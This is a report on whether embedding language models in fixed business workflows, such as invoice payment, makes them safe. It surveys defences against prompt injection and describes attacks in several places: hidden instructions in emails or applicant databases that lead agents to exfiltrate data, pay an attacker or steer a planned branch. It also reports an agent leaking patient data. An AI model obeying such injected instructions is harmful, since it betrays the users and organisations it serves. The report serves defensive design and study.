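# Language models inside fixed business workflows: does the constraint make them safe?

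## What does it mean to put a language model inside a fixed workflow?

A fixed workflow is a business process that ordinary software runs, following steps, order and branches that people wrote down in advance. Organisations now add large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to these workflows. At a set point, called an LLM step, the software sends the model some text to read, classify, extract from or write something about. The model returns an answer, and the software carries on. The model affects the rest of the process only through that answer.

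In a fixed workflow, code written beforehand sets the control flow, meaning the order in which steps run and the rules that decide which step comes next. The main alternative is an agent, a system in which the model chooses which actions to take and in what order as it goes. Many organisations choose the fixed workflow and present it as a way to limit misbehaviour, reasoning that a model that can only fill in a form cannot do much damage.

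Office automation is older than language models, and classical robotic process automation (RPA) doesn't use them. RPA software carries out office tasks by operating other programs, often through their screens, under preset rules. A single automated routine, called a bot, might open a spreadsheet, copy a figure, log in to the accounting system and paste the figure into a field, then do the same for the next thousand rows.

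### An example: paying invoices

Suppose a company receives 20,000 invoices a month by email. An LLM reads each one, extracts the vendor, amount and due date, and proposes one of three routes: pay, send to a clerk, or reject. Ordinary code then runs a schema check, an automatic test that the output has the required fields and that each holds a sensible value, such as a number for the amount. Next, the code finds the purchase order, the record of what the company agreed to buy, and checks that the invoice amount is within 2% of the amount on the order. For a $5,000 order, the invoice must be between $4,900 and $5,100. If the LLM proposed "pay" and every check passes, the code sends the money, but only to a bank account already on file for that vendor. An invoice that fails a check becomes an exception, a case that the rules do not cover, and goes to a clerk.

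All these figures are illustrative. The volume matters because, with this many invoices, even a low error rate produces many errors. If one invoice in a hundred has an error, that makes 200 errors a month.

The model in this example never touches the payment system. Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that an LLM can only produce text. The software around it carries out any action and holds the passwords. Here that software accepts four values from the model and ignores everything else. But the model uses one of those values to choose which of three routes, all written by the company, each invoice takes. The claim that "software decides what happens next" therefore describes the set of possible routes better than the choice among them.

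### From script to agent

A company could automate the same job with no model at all, or hand nearly all of it to one.

| Arrangement | What decides the next step | The invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Script or RPA bot, no model | Preset rules | A bot copies the total from a known place on a known form |
| Fixed workflow, one LLM step | Code, using the model's answer | The example above |
| Fixed workflow, several LLM steps | Code, using several answers | One step reads the invoice, another drafts a query to the vendor |
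| Agent with written procedures | The model, with the procedures as guidance | The agent reads the company's payment rules and decides how to apply them |
| Agent with a goal and tools | The model | "Deal with this month's invoices", with access to email, accounts and payments |

An agent with written procedures differs from a fixed workflow, though the two are easy to confuse because both may rest on the same rulebook. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) proposes a shared store of company process knowledge that gives agents useful context but, as the paper states, does not formally constrain them. An agent that has read "match every invoice to a purchase order" will probably do so, but it still has to decide whether to apply the rule, whereas code that contains the rule applies it automatically.

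Weber's survey of 22 systems suggests telling the arrangements apart by counting the model calls per task. In a workflow, the process fixes the number, so someone could say before an invoice arrives how many times the model will run on it. In coding agents, which write and run software, the number has no upper bound.

### Where the distinction comes from, and whether it has held

The current usage goes back to *Building effective agents*, a post that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for the AI developer Anthropic in December 2024. It defines workflows as systems "where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which LLMs direct their own processes and use of tools. Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to find the simplest arrangement that works, and say that a single well-prepared model call is enough for many applications.

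In a note also headed *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison complained that people who talked about "agents" mostly assumed everyone shared their definition, and he praised Anthropic's post for stating one and sticking to it. *Building Effective Agents*, part of the documentation for the programming framework Spring AI, repeats the post's distinction nearly word for word. Anthropic kept the distinction in a later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*.

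Two years later, writers still draw this distinction, though they describe it in different terms. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, cite Anthropic and focus on when the control flow is set. In a workflow, people fix it at design time and the model fills in the adaptive steps. Their paper reports on a global bank's trial of ten commercial and open-source platforms. Most of the company deployments they observed were workflows of this kind, though they give no count, and they argue that buyers should look for the least autonomy that reliably gets the job done. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, define an agent as a system that plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. They class a system without that loop as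 an LLM workflow or just a prompt.

Weber finds, however, that the terminology for agents has not converged, and uses "AI agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, which would make the invoice reader an agent. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) observes that business process professionals often lack a clear idea of what an agent is. A product label is therefore poor evidence of how much freedom a model has.

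Anthropic uses "workflow" more broadly than this report does. Its usage includes orchestrator-workers, an arrangement in which a central LLM breaks a task into subtasks that nobody listed in advance and delegates them to other LLMs. Weber classes that arrangement as autonomous. Fixed workflows in this report meet Weber's stricter condition that a workflow may contain conditional branches, but no model composes the sequence of steps as it runs.

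### The advocates' case

The argument for fixing the steps is that it limits what the model can do. In the invoice example, even the model's worst answer is still a vendor, an amount, a date and one of three routes. It cannot email a customer, open a new vendor account or change the tolerance, because no code turns its text into those actions. The permitted actions at each step are those that the workflow's code and access rights allow, and the list is short enough for a reviewer to read in an afternoon.

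Small steps are also easier to test. A team can run last year's invoices through the LLM step, compare the answers with what the clerks recorded, and get an error rate for each field. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, written around the start of 2025, calls this approach "structured automation". The model interprets what people want, while critical operations are carried out by workflows that engineers can test, version and maintain like any other software. The essay contrasts this with "prompt and pray", in which the business logic is written into the prompt. A well-known argument for structured automation is that errors compound. If a model handles each action correctly 90% of the time and a task needs five in a row, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

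That calculation assumes the errors are independent, and the 90% figure is out of date, given how fast agents have improved since late 2024. It also applies to any chain of model calls, including one in a fixed workflow. But the workflow makes fewer calls, and the code between them can catch a bad answer before the next step uses it.

A fixed workflow also leaves an audit trail. *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) compares a workflow to a recipe and an agent to a chef who improvises. When a dish goes wrong, the recipe at least shows what should have happened at each stage. The paper's worked example is a law firm that reviews contracts. Fixed logic identifies the type of contract, targeted model calls extract the key clauses into predefined fields, rules compare those fields with the firm's policy, a model drafts a summary, and a senior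 lawyer signs it off. The firm can then tell a client or a regulator how it reached a recommendation.

A fixed workflow also makes it easier to limit what the model can access. An agent that might need any system tends to receive access to many. Bulycheva and Schmedders cite a health technology firm that disclosed a breach affecting more than 483,000 patients after a semi-autonomous agent pushed confidential data into unsecured workflows. The invoice reader needs only one email at a time, and if it has no access to the payroll database, its mistakes can't expose the payroll.

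One objection to fixed workflows is that no one can write a path for every odd case. In response, the O'Reilly essay proposes letting models improvise on rare, low-risk requests, logging the results, and turning those that prove frequent into tested workflows. Bousetouane (2025), in *Agentic Systems*, sees the same rigidity as a reason to prefer agents, because fixed steps give consistency but cannot adapt when conditions change.

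This case is serious but modest. Bulycheva and Schmedders accept that models will always produce some false statements and that firms must design around them, so they promise to contain errors rather than eliminate them. The evidence is weaker than the reasoning. The contract review is hypothetical, the O'Reilly essay relies on a collection of company deployments and a few success stories, and neither piece compares error counts for the same job with and without a fixed workflow. The contract example also has a human gate, a point where a person must approve before anything takes effect, so some of its safety comes from the lawyer. The invoice workflow has no human gate on its "pay" route.

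### Drexler's bounded services

A more theoretical version of the argument predates today's language models. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed thinking of advanced AI in terms of services, and objected to the habit of picturing it as a single agent with its own goals. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, with "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Translation is a typical example, since the system receives a text, returns a translation, and is then finished. It might draw on enormous knowledge of the world and still not need a long-term plan.

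In this picture, developers control each component largely by deciding what information goes in, what it may remember and how much computation it gets. A component cannot pass on information it does not have, whatever happens inside it. Developers can also test components one by one, which avoids the difficulty of testing an agent that might have reasons to deceive its testers. The invoice reader fits this description closely, since it takes in one email, returns four values and keeps nothing.

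Drexler did not claim that this settles the matter. He found "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that services coupled together might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended.

In 2019 Drexler expected components to be narrow as well as enclosed, so that they would reliably lack skills far from their system's task. That no longer holds, since a model that reads invoices today can also write software and argue a legal point. Drexler's review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, concedes that the report had envisioned specialised systems and that LLMs make general agents easier to achieve than it had supposed. It also notes that LLMs can play the part of a badly behaved agent if something prompts them to. The safety of a fixed workflow therefore depends almost entirely on its limits on inputs, outputs and memory, because the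 model inside it can no longer be assumed to lack the skills to do harm.

### Why RPA is a useful test, and where it falls short

LLM steps are too new to have a long public record, but robotic process automation (RPA) has one. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government, began using bots in 2018 and had 119 active by December 2022, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). The auditors warned that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone knew something was wrong. Even without a language model, software limited to a few permitted actions can do a great deal of damage if it performs them quickly and wrongly.

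The US housing department, HUD, reported 14 bots in use and 13,644 working hours saved a year, but its inspector general found seven bots and 1,015 hours, according to the Federal Times article *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (2023). An audit of the US tax authority's programme, which Tax Notes published, found that nobody could determine the true cost of its RPA projects without more detailed records, and that the programme had no effective governance structure. GSA had claimed to save more than 240,000 hours a year without evidence for the figure, though by June 2026 its inspector general was satisfied that managers had taken the corrective steps it asked for.

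These audits deal mostly with savings, costs and security, and cover government bodies in one country. They bear on safety because an audit trail protects people only if someone reads it, and a department that miscounts its bots is unlikely to be reading their audit trails closely. The two technologies also overlap. Weber notes that established RPA platforms now offer ready-made blocks that call an LLM, so an LLM step may well run in the same product, under the same managers, as the bots that the auditors examined.

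The comparison is weakest at the LLM step. The GSA inspector general's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) describes a bot as "rules-based software". A bot follows its rules exactly, including the bad ones, and engineers can usually trace a wrong result to a rule or to a change in the data. An LLM interprets its input, and Reid and colleagues list ways it can be unreliable, including fabricated answers, misplaced confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the wording of a prompt. An LLM can also take instructions from the text of an email, whereas a bot that copies out the text cannot.

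RPA also screened out difficult work, because it could only automate tasks that people could reduce to rules. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) argues that LLMs remove this yes-or-no test, since they can attempt almost any task with varying success. The LLM step therefore tends to receive ambiguous cases that RPA bots never handled.

If a vendor moves the total to another corner of the invoice, an RPA bot that looks in the old place may stop, while a model will probably still find the total, so the RPA record may overstate how often LLM workflows break. But if the total is missing, the bot finds an empty field, while the model may supply a plausible number. The RPA record probably understates how often LLM workflows make errors of that kind.

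## Which kinds of misbehaviour does a fixed workflow rule out?

A fixed workflow rules out any action that its code does not contain. Suppose the model in the invoice example, confused or misled, returns the words "email the customer list to this address". The workflow might put those words in the vendor field, where they match no purchase order, so it sends the invoice to a clerk and no email goes out.

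The same mechanism keeps the steps in order even when nobody is attacking. According to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026), a main agent that organises work purely through prompting may loop, skip a required step, or act before checking a precondition. In the invoice workflow, by contrast, the payment always comes after the purchase-order check.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) attributes this difference to the nature of the work. Summarising a text has many acceptable results, so a system that samples its output can do it well, whereas looping, branching and sequencing are correct only when they run exactly as specified. The paper concludes that the weakness is structural rather than a lack of capability. That is right about guarantees, but the argument includes no estimate of how often a strong model actually skips a step.

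Researchers call this property control-flow integrity, a term borrowed from software security. Under the definition in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), a system has it if execution stays within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Data that arrives later may decide which branch of the plan the system takes, but cannot add a branch. An invoice can therefore still influence whether it gets paid, and control-flow integrity does not guarantee that the amount is right.

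### Sixty million sequences against three routes

An agent doing the invoice job might have six tools, for reading email, searching the accounts, opening a purchase order, editing a vendor's record, sending email and making a payment. If it makes ten moves and may use any tool at each, it has 6¹⁰, or 60,466,176, possible sequences. The workflow has only three routes, and none of them includes editing a vendor's record. It therefore rules out a short and expensive sequence in which someone persuades the agent by email to replace a vendor's bank details and then pay that vendor.

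These numbers count possibilities and do not measure risk. Most of the 60 million sequences are pointless rather than harmful, such as reading the same email ten times, and an agent does not choose among them at random. A workflow that paid every invoice on arrival, including fraudulent ones, would have only one route, fewer than the example, but would be much more dangerous. Payments of $50 and $5 million also count as the same move. To estimate the risk, the company would need to know how likely each harmful sequence is and how much it would cost.

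The count does measure how much there is to check. A reviewer can follow three routes from start to finish and ask what happens if the model picks the wrong one, which would be impossible with 60 million routes.

### Patterns that keep untrusted content away from actions

Much of the research on this mechanism concerns prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. Content from outside the organisation's control, such as an emailed invoice, is untrusted. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection. They look instead for restricted designs that are still useful. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must be unable to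 trigger any consequential action.

The invoice workflow breaks a literal reading of this rule, because its purpose is to pay people who send invoices. It can only limit which payments an email can cause. The patterns differ in how closely they follow the rule and how much usefulness they give up.

The action selector is the most restrictive pattern. The model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. A customer service bot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Text hidden in the order data cannot influence the model, but the bot also cannot use that data to decide what to do next, and it cannot help with requests outside its list of actions. The route choice in the invoice workflow is similar, except that the model reads text from a stranger who wants the invoice paid.

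Plan-then-execute lets the agent see the results of its tool calls, but fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and writing one email to one address. A malicious calendar entry can change the body of that email but cannot add a second email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds that the agent should hold only the tool it needs for the current step, so that an injection during a calculation cannot make it send an email. The paper also notes that the agent cannot correct a bad plan unless the design allows re-planning. A fixed workflow is stricter than plan-then-execute because people write and test one plan for all cases, instead of having a model write a new plan for each request.

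Map-reduce suits jobs with many documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that must find this month's invoices in a set of files and email them to the accounting department. A separate model call reads each file and may return only yes or no, and a later stage emails the files marked yes. A malicious file can therefore only get itself marked as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by writing an invoice. However, because each call reads only one file, the first stage cannot detect that someone has billed twice for the same work.

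The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the job between two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads the content but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model can then give an instruction to send the report to that label without seeing the address. Hidden instructions never reach a model that could act on them, although the address itself may still be the attacker's. The drawback is that the privileged model cannot adapt its plan to what the document contains.

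In CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a privileged model turns the user's request into a Python program before any untrusted content arrives. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check those values against security policies before a tool uses them.

Context minimisation deals with a hostile user rather than a hostile document. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to give a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's message from the model's input, and then has the model write a reply from the results. Deleting the message removes the instruction along with everything else the customer wrote, so the reply cannot use any detail that the query failed to capture.

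### A reference agent that never obeys

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for their patterns informally. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026) mathematically analyses agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted content. Dongol verified every theorem with the proof checker Isabelle/HOL, so the open question is how well the mathematics fits real systems.

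Under noninterference, a classical definition of security, an agent leaks if anything an attacker sees depends on the user's private data. By that definition, an assistant leaks when it answers meeting requests with its owner's availability, even if the owner wants it to. Dongol therefore compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent, which runs the same plan with the same permissions, but whose model treats untrusted content only as data, never as instructions.

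Take two runs of the real agent, t₁ and t₂, in which the attacker supplies the same content but the private data differ. If the attacker sees different things in the two runs, the attacker has learned something about the private data. Dongol calls such a pair a leak:

Act(t₁) = Act(t₂) and Obs(t₁) ≠ Obs(t₂),

where Act records what the attacker supplied and Obs what the attacker saw. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every leak it has, the reference agent has a leak between the same private data. The reference may need different content from the attacker to produce it.

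If an email tells the meeting assistant to send its owner's calendar and the model obeys, its behaviour passes the test, because a genuine meeting request would have led the reference agent to disclose the same information. If an email gets the assistant to send a password reset code, its behaviour fails, because no email makes the reference agent send one.

### Why the fence has to come first

In Dongol's model, a monitor, which is ordinary software, allows or refuses each tool call and each read of untrusted content. A fence is a rule in the monitor that withdraws tools once untrusted content arrives.

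One of Dongol's examples is an agent that looks up its user's account number, reads an email and summarises it. The plan doesn't include fetching a web page, but the agent has a tool that can. An attacker sends an email instructing the agent to fetch an address with the account number at the end, then reads the number from the request. With a fence, the monitor withdraws the fetch tool when the agent reads the email. The model may still try to fetch the page, but the monitor blocks the call, so no request reaches the attacker.

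The fence theorem generalises this. Every plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof matches the real agent to the reference agent step by step. Whenever the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor silently refuses it and the reference agent waits. At every other step both agents do the same thing under the same monitor, so the attacker sees the same messages from both.

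Whether a restriction works depends on when it takes effect. In three further examples, the agent can send messages, and the plan includes a "lock" step that removes this ability.

| Version | Order of steps | When an injected message can get out | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read email, read secret, lock | Between the email and the lock | The secret, once the agent has read it |
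| Middle fence | Read email, lock, read secret | Between the email and the lock | Private data left in memory from earlier work |
| Early fence | Lock, read email, read secret | Never | Nothing |

The middle fence fails because the agent may already hold other information worth stealing, even though it has not yet read the secret when the fence takes effect. Relative security was originally defined for processors that run instructions ahead of time, where a fence can go just before the vulnerable code. An injection adds its own call that leaks data, and the model may make that call at any time after reading the email, so the fence has to come before the model reads the email.

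### What the theorem leaves out

A monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and is equally useless. An agent that must reply after reading an email could not do so if the fence covered sending. Dongol says developers must check task completion separately.

The definition can also count a serious disclosure as secure. Suppose a service lets anyone guess a secret code and answers "right" or "wrong", and an injection makes the agent send the code itself. The definition allows this because, for any two possible codes, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case, and the fence theorem also holds under that version. However, the theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the moment when the model obeys depends on neither the secrets nor the monitor's replies.

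For a business process, the most important limitation of relative security is that it covers leaks but not hijacked actions. An injection can make an agent pay the wrong person without revealing anything. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the method to actions with a test called relative integrity. Given the same trusted inputs, an attacker may cause only behaviour that some attacker could also cause in the reference agent. The fence theorem also extends to this test.

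In Dongol's example, a user tells an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice hides an instruction to pay Mallory an extra £1,000, an agent that obeys it fails the test, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. An agent that deletes Bob's email afterwards also fails, because the reference agent never deletes anything during this task. But an agent that obeys an instruction to change the payee to Mallory passes, because Mallory could have got the same payment by sending an invoice with that name in the payee field.

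The fixed invoice workflow blocks the extra payment and the deletion because no route through it contains them. The rule that money goes only to bank accounts already on file stops the payment to Mallory. Without that rule, the company could still pay a thief even with perfect control flow. An agent that pays Mallory on every run, whatever the invoice says, also satisfies relative integrity, because the payment comes from a bug in the plan and the attacker didn't cause it.

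### Conditions for a real deployment

These results apply only if the running system matches the description. Dongol lists seven assumptions, and for a company with a fixed workflow the main requirements are these:

- Code alone runs the plan. The model cannot skip or change a step, and it can reach tools and untrusted sources only through software that checks each request.
- Access rights match the steps. A step that reads invoices has no right to edit vendor records, and the model sees only the private data that the step needs.
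- No tool that an injection could misuse stays available to the model after it has read untrusted content.

The invoice reader meets the last condition because it never has tools, but it could still break the second. Suppose the company puts other vendors' prices into the prompt for comparison, and a later step emails the vendor a model-drafted query. An injection could get the prices copied into the draft, and the code would send it as planned. Dongol proves a leak of this kind for a dual LLM agent whose quarantined model can quote private notes in an answer that the agent then sends as planned.

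An agent that handles emails in a loop must get its tools back at some point. If the previous email is still in the model's input, instructions in it can affect how the agent uses those tools. The workflow should therefore clear the input completely before each new item. It must also trust only records that outsiders can't change. Dongol notes that a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source, and the same goes for a list of vendor bank accounts that vendors can edit themselves.

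A workflow with several LLM steps is also vulnerable where one step's answer enters another step's prompt. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator directed them. The user wanted a summary sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained hidden instructions to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator pasted the summary, which included those instructions, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated them as part of its task and sent the email. A company can avoid this by treating any text derived from untrusted content as untrusted, however many steps it has passed through.

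### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually measure how much isolation reduces performance on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it for teams of agents and tested CaMeL and their own version, multi-CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text out of the instructions that agents pass to each other. The figures show the share of tasks completed without an attack present.

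| Model | No isolation | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (the 45 tasks it did not refuse) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

The strongest models lose the fewest tasks under isolation, though with so few tasks each figure could be off by 7 to 11 points. Across the five models tested, CaMeL cut the average share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. However, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without isolation, so on this test isolation made it complete fewer tasks without measurably improving its security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks exist, and that a large red-teaming exercise succeeded against every frontier model it covered.

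Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes the need for another action became clear only after a tool returned its result, and the program had no branch for it. Results also vary widely with the set-up. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that in one run on the original AgentDojo, an adapted CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, and none of the 629 attempted attacks succeeded.

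AgentDojo probably understates how often an agent fails at open-ended work when its plan is fixed in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan along the way. They built 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the agent learns from the shop's website that it must log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in their main comparison. Without a defence, three of those models completed between 52% and 60%. The models are old by now, but under CaMeL a stronger one would still have to plan for every such change in advance.

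Planning for everything that might happen is possible up to a point. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner wrote branches for whatever might appear there. The plans averaged about 40 branches, against about 4 for AgentDojo, and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), 87.8% of attacks steered this system into a harmful planned branch. But limits fixed in advance for each branch stopped every attack and kept 97% of ordinary performance.

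These losses should be much smaller in a fixed workflow when the case is routine. In the benchmarks, a model plans for an unfamiliar request without seeing the data, but people who design an invoice process have seen thousands of invoices. For a case that nobody foresaw, the workflow has the same problem as CaMeL, except that it can pass the case to a clerk.

Newer designs try to recover the lost tasks by relaxing the isolation. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents GAAP, a system that can plan in several rounds. It performs about as well on AgentDojo as an agent with no defence, and its structure causes failures in about 4% of tasks. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports completion rates comparable to CaMeL's for a single agent that both makes the plan and carries it out.

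*Trident* (2026) is designed for tasks that a plan fixed in advance cannot finish, such as "take care of" whatever a caterer requests by email. Its planner never reads the email, but it can query a quarantined model that must choose from a limited set of answers, for example on whether the email contains an invoice. A monitor caps the total information these answers can carry, and the system separately caps the information carried by signals such as refused calls. If the two caps total b bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action. On 45 tasks of this kind, *Trident* completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model. With a person approving calls that fell outside its rules, no tested attack succeeded.

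The invoice workflow already works this way. A vendor's email can influence what the workflow does next only through a choice among three routes, which carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and through the checks it passes or fails. The vendor name and the amount can carry far more information, but they don't affect the control flow until ordinary code compares them with the company's own records.

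## What can a model still do wrong inside a permitted step?

A fixed workflow determines what happens after the model answers, but the answer can be wrong even when every step runs in the correct order. In the invoice example, the model can misread an amount or send a good invoice down the wrong route. If the company also has the model write to vendors, it can tell them something false or confidential. The model can treat some vendors worse than others, in a pattern that can't be seen from any single invoice.

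### False values in valid fields

Suppose a vendor bills $4,920 against a $5,000 order and the model reads $5,020. The workflow accepts the value because it is a number within 2% of the order, and the company overpays by $100. The 2% check would have stopped a reading of $9,420. A wrong due date gets through more easily, because the workflow compares only the amount with the order. "03/06" means 3 June in London and 6 March in New York, and a schema check accepts both. A wrong vendor name could cost the most. If two suppliers with similar names each have an open order for about $5,000, the money can go to an account that is on file but belongs to the wrong company.

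Models now rarely get the format wrong, but the values they fill in are less reliable. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extracting structured data, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the required schema in about 98% of calls. Annotators for the same dataset checked 100 model-written drafts, all of which met the schema, and changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%). In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models produced valid output, but the best scores for correct values were 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio. In one subject area of *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests extraction from PDF files, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% passed.

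Those benchmarks are harder than reading a vendor, an amount and a date. Gómez and Sánchez (2026) tested two models on a closer task, extracting data from 2,400 synthetic Spanish bills, in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*. The better one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached an F1 score of 97.61%. F1 combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of the values on the page that the model found. Without a worked example in the prompt, scores were more than 19 points lower. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an old model, and a current one should do better.

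If the model misreads 1% of invoices, it makes 200 errors a month. If the checks catch 80% of them, 160 go to a clerk and 40 take effect each month, or 480 a year. Halving the error rate would reduce the 40 to 20, and so would catching 90% of errors instead of 80%.

The result depends heavily on what the 1% refers to. If it applies to each of the model's four values, the chance of at least one error on an invoice is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. That makes 788 faulty invoices a month, and 158 of them get past the checks. The errors may also cluster. Gómez and Sánchez found that a bill's layout largely determined how hard it was to read, so a single vendor with an awkward template could account for most of the 40.

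Fixed code prevents some payment errors that agents make. In nine banking tasks from *Bank-World* (2026), agents needed approval for a specific amount before carrying out a transaction. In 41 of the 255 attempts that went ahead, the agent had no approval or used the wrong amount. One Gemini attempt transferred $51,800 when the approval covered $43,650. Code that releases only the approved amount would have blocked all 41. But if the approved amount came from a misread invoice, the same code would pay the wrong amount.

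### How errors add up over several steps

A company might split the job among several LLM steps, with one reading the invoice, another matching its lines to the order, and a third deciding what to ask the vendor. If each step goes wrong on 1% of invoices, the errors are independent, and any one error makes the result wrong, then a workflow with *n* steps handles a share of 0.99ⁿ of invoices correctly.

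| LLM steps | Invoices with an error | Faulty invoices per month | Left after checks catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 200 | 40 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 594 | 119 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 980 | 196 |
| 8 | 7.7% | 1,545 | 309 |

These totals assume that the steps fail independently, which probably makes them too high. A smudged scan is hard for every step that reads it, and if all the steps failed on the same 200 invoices, the total would stay at 200 however many steps there were. But a step that receives only the previous step's answer cannot correct an error in it. A model that receives "$5,020" without the invoice cannot detect that the vendor wrote $4,920.

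One remedy is to run each step several times and take a vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that split the review of a $47,832.15 invoice into eight actions and gave each to five agents. All five agreed on the first six actions. On the seventh, one agent added up a column wrongly, so the system brought in more agents and settled the total by eight votes to one. The review found an overcharge of $234.18. Voting works well against random slips like that one, although ordinary code would have added up the column correctly the first time. But a 5–0 vote doesn't rule out a misreading that all five agents share.

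### Using one model to check another

The same question arises when a second model call reads each invoice and the workflow flags any disagreement. Let *p* be the error rate of each reading and ρ the correlation between their errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always fall on the same invoices. The chance that both readings are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With *p* at 1% and no correlation, both readings are wrong on 2 of the 20,000 invoices. That number rises to 44 with a correlation of 0.21 and to 79 with 0.39. These are upper limits on the number of wrong invoices the comparison misses, since two wrong readings may differ, in which case the comparison catches the error.

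Those two correlations come from tests in which LLMs judged text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average of 0.21 among ten judges, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 among nine. By a standard formula, *k* judges with average correlation ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, so the ten were worth about 3.5 and the nine about 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. The correlation for invoice reading could be higher or lower, and a company would have to measure it on its own documents.

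A model that checks its own work is likely to do worse than these mixed panels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were individually accurate. Two excellent models may therefore give less protection together than their separate scores suggest. Adding a different type of system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

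Checking an invoice against its purchase order has an advantage over using any second reader. A confusing invoice could mislead both readers, but it can't affect the order, which the company wrote before the invoice arrived.

### The wrong choice from an allowed menu

The checks in the invoice workflow apply only to the "pay" route. If the model proposes "reject" for a valid invoice, no code catches the error and the vendor goes unpaid. Proposing "send to a clerk" is harmless for any one invoice but expensive if the model does it too often. If the share of invoices sent to clerks rises from 5% to 15%, the clerks receive 3,000 a month instead of 1,000.

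An Australian telecommunications company reportedly had this problem in 2018 with an AI system that predates today's LLMs. Its bot handled every network fault that customers reported and had three predefined actions: fix the fault remotely, send a technician, or pass the case to a human operator. Within weeks it was sending far too many technicians, the most expensive option. The bot mishandled faults that only an experienced operator could understand.

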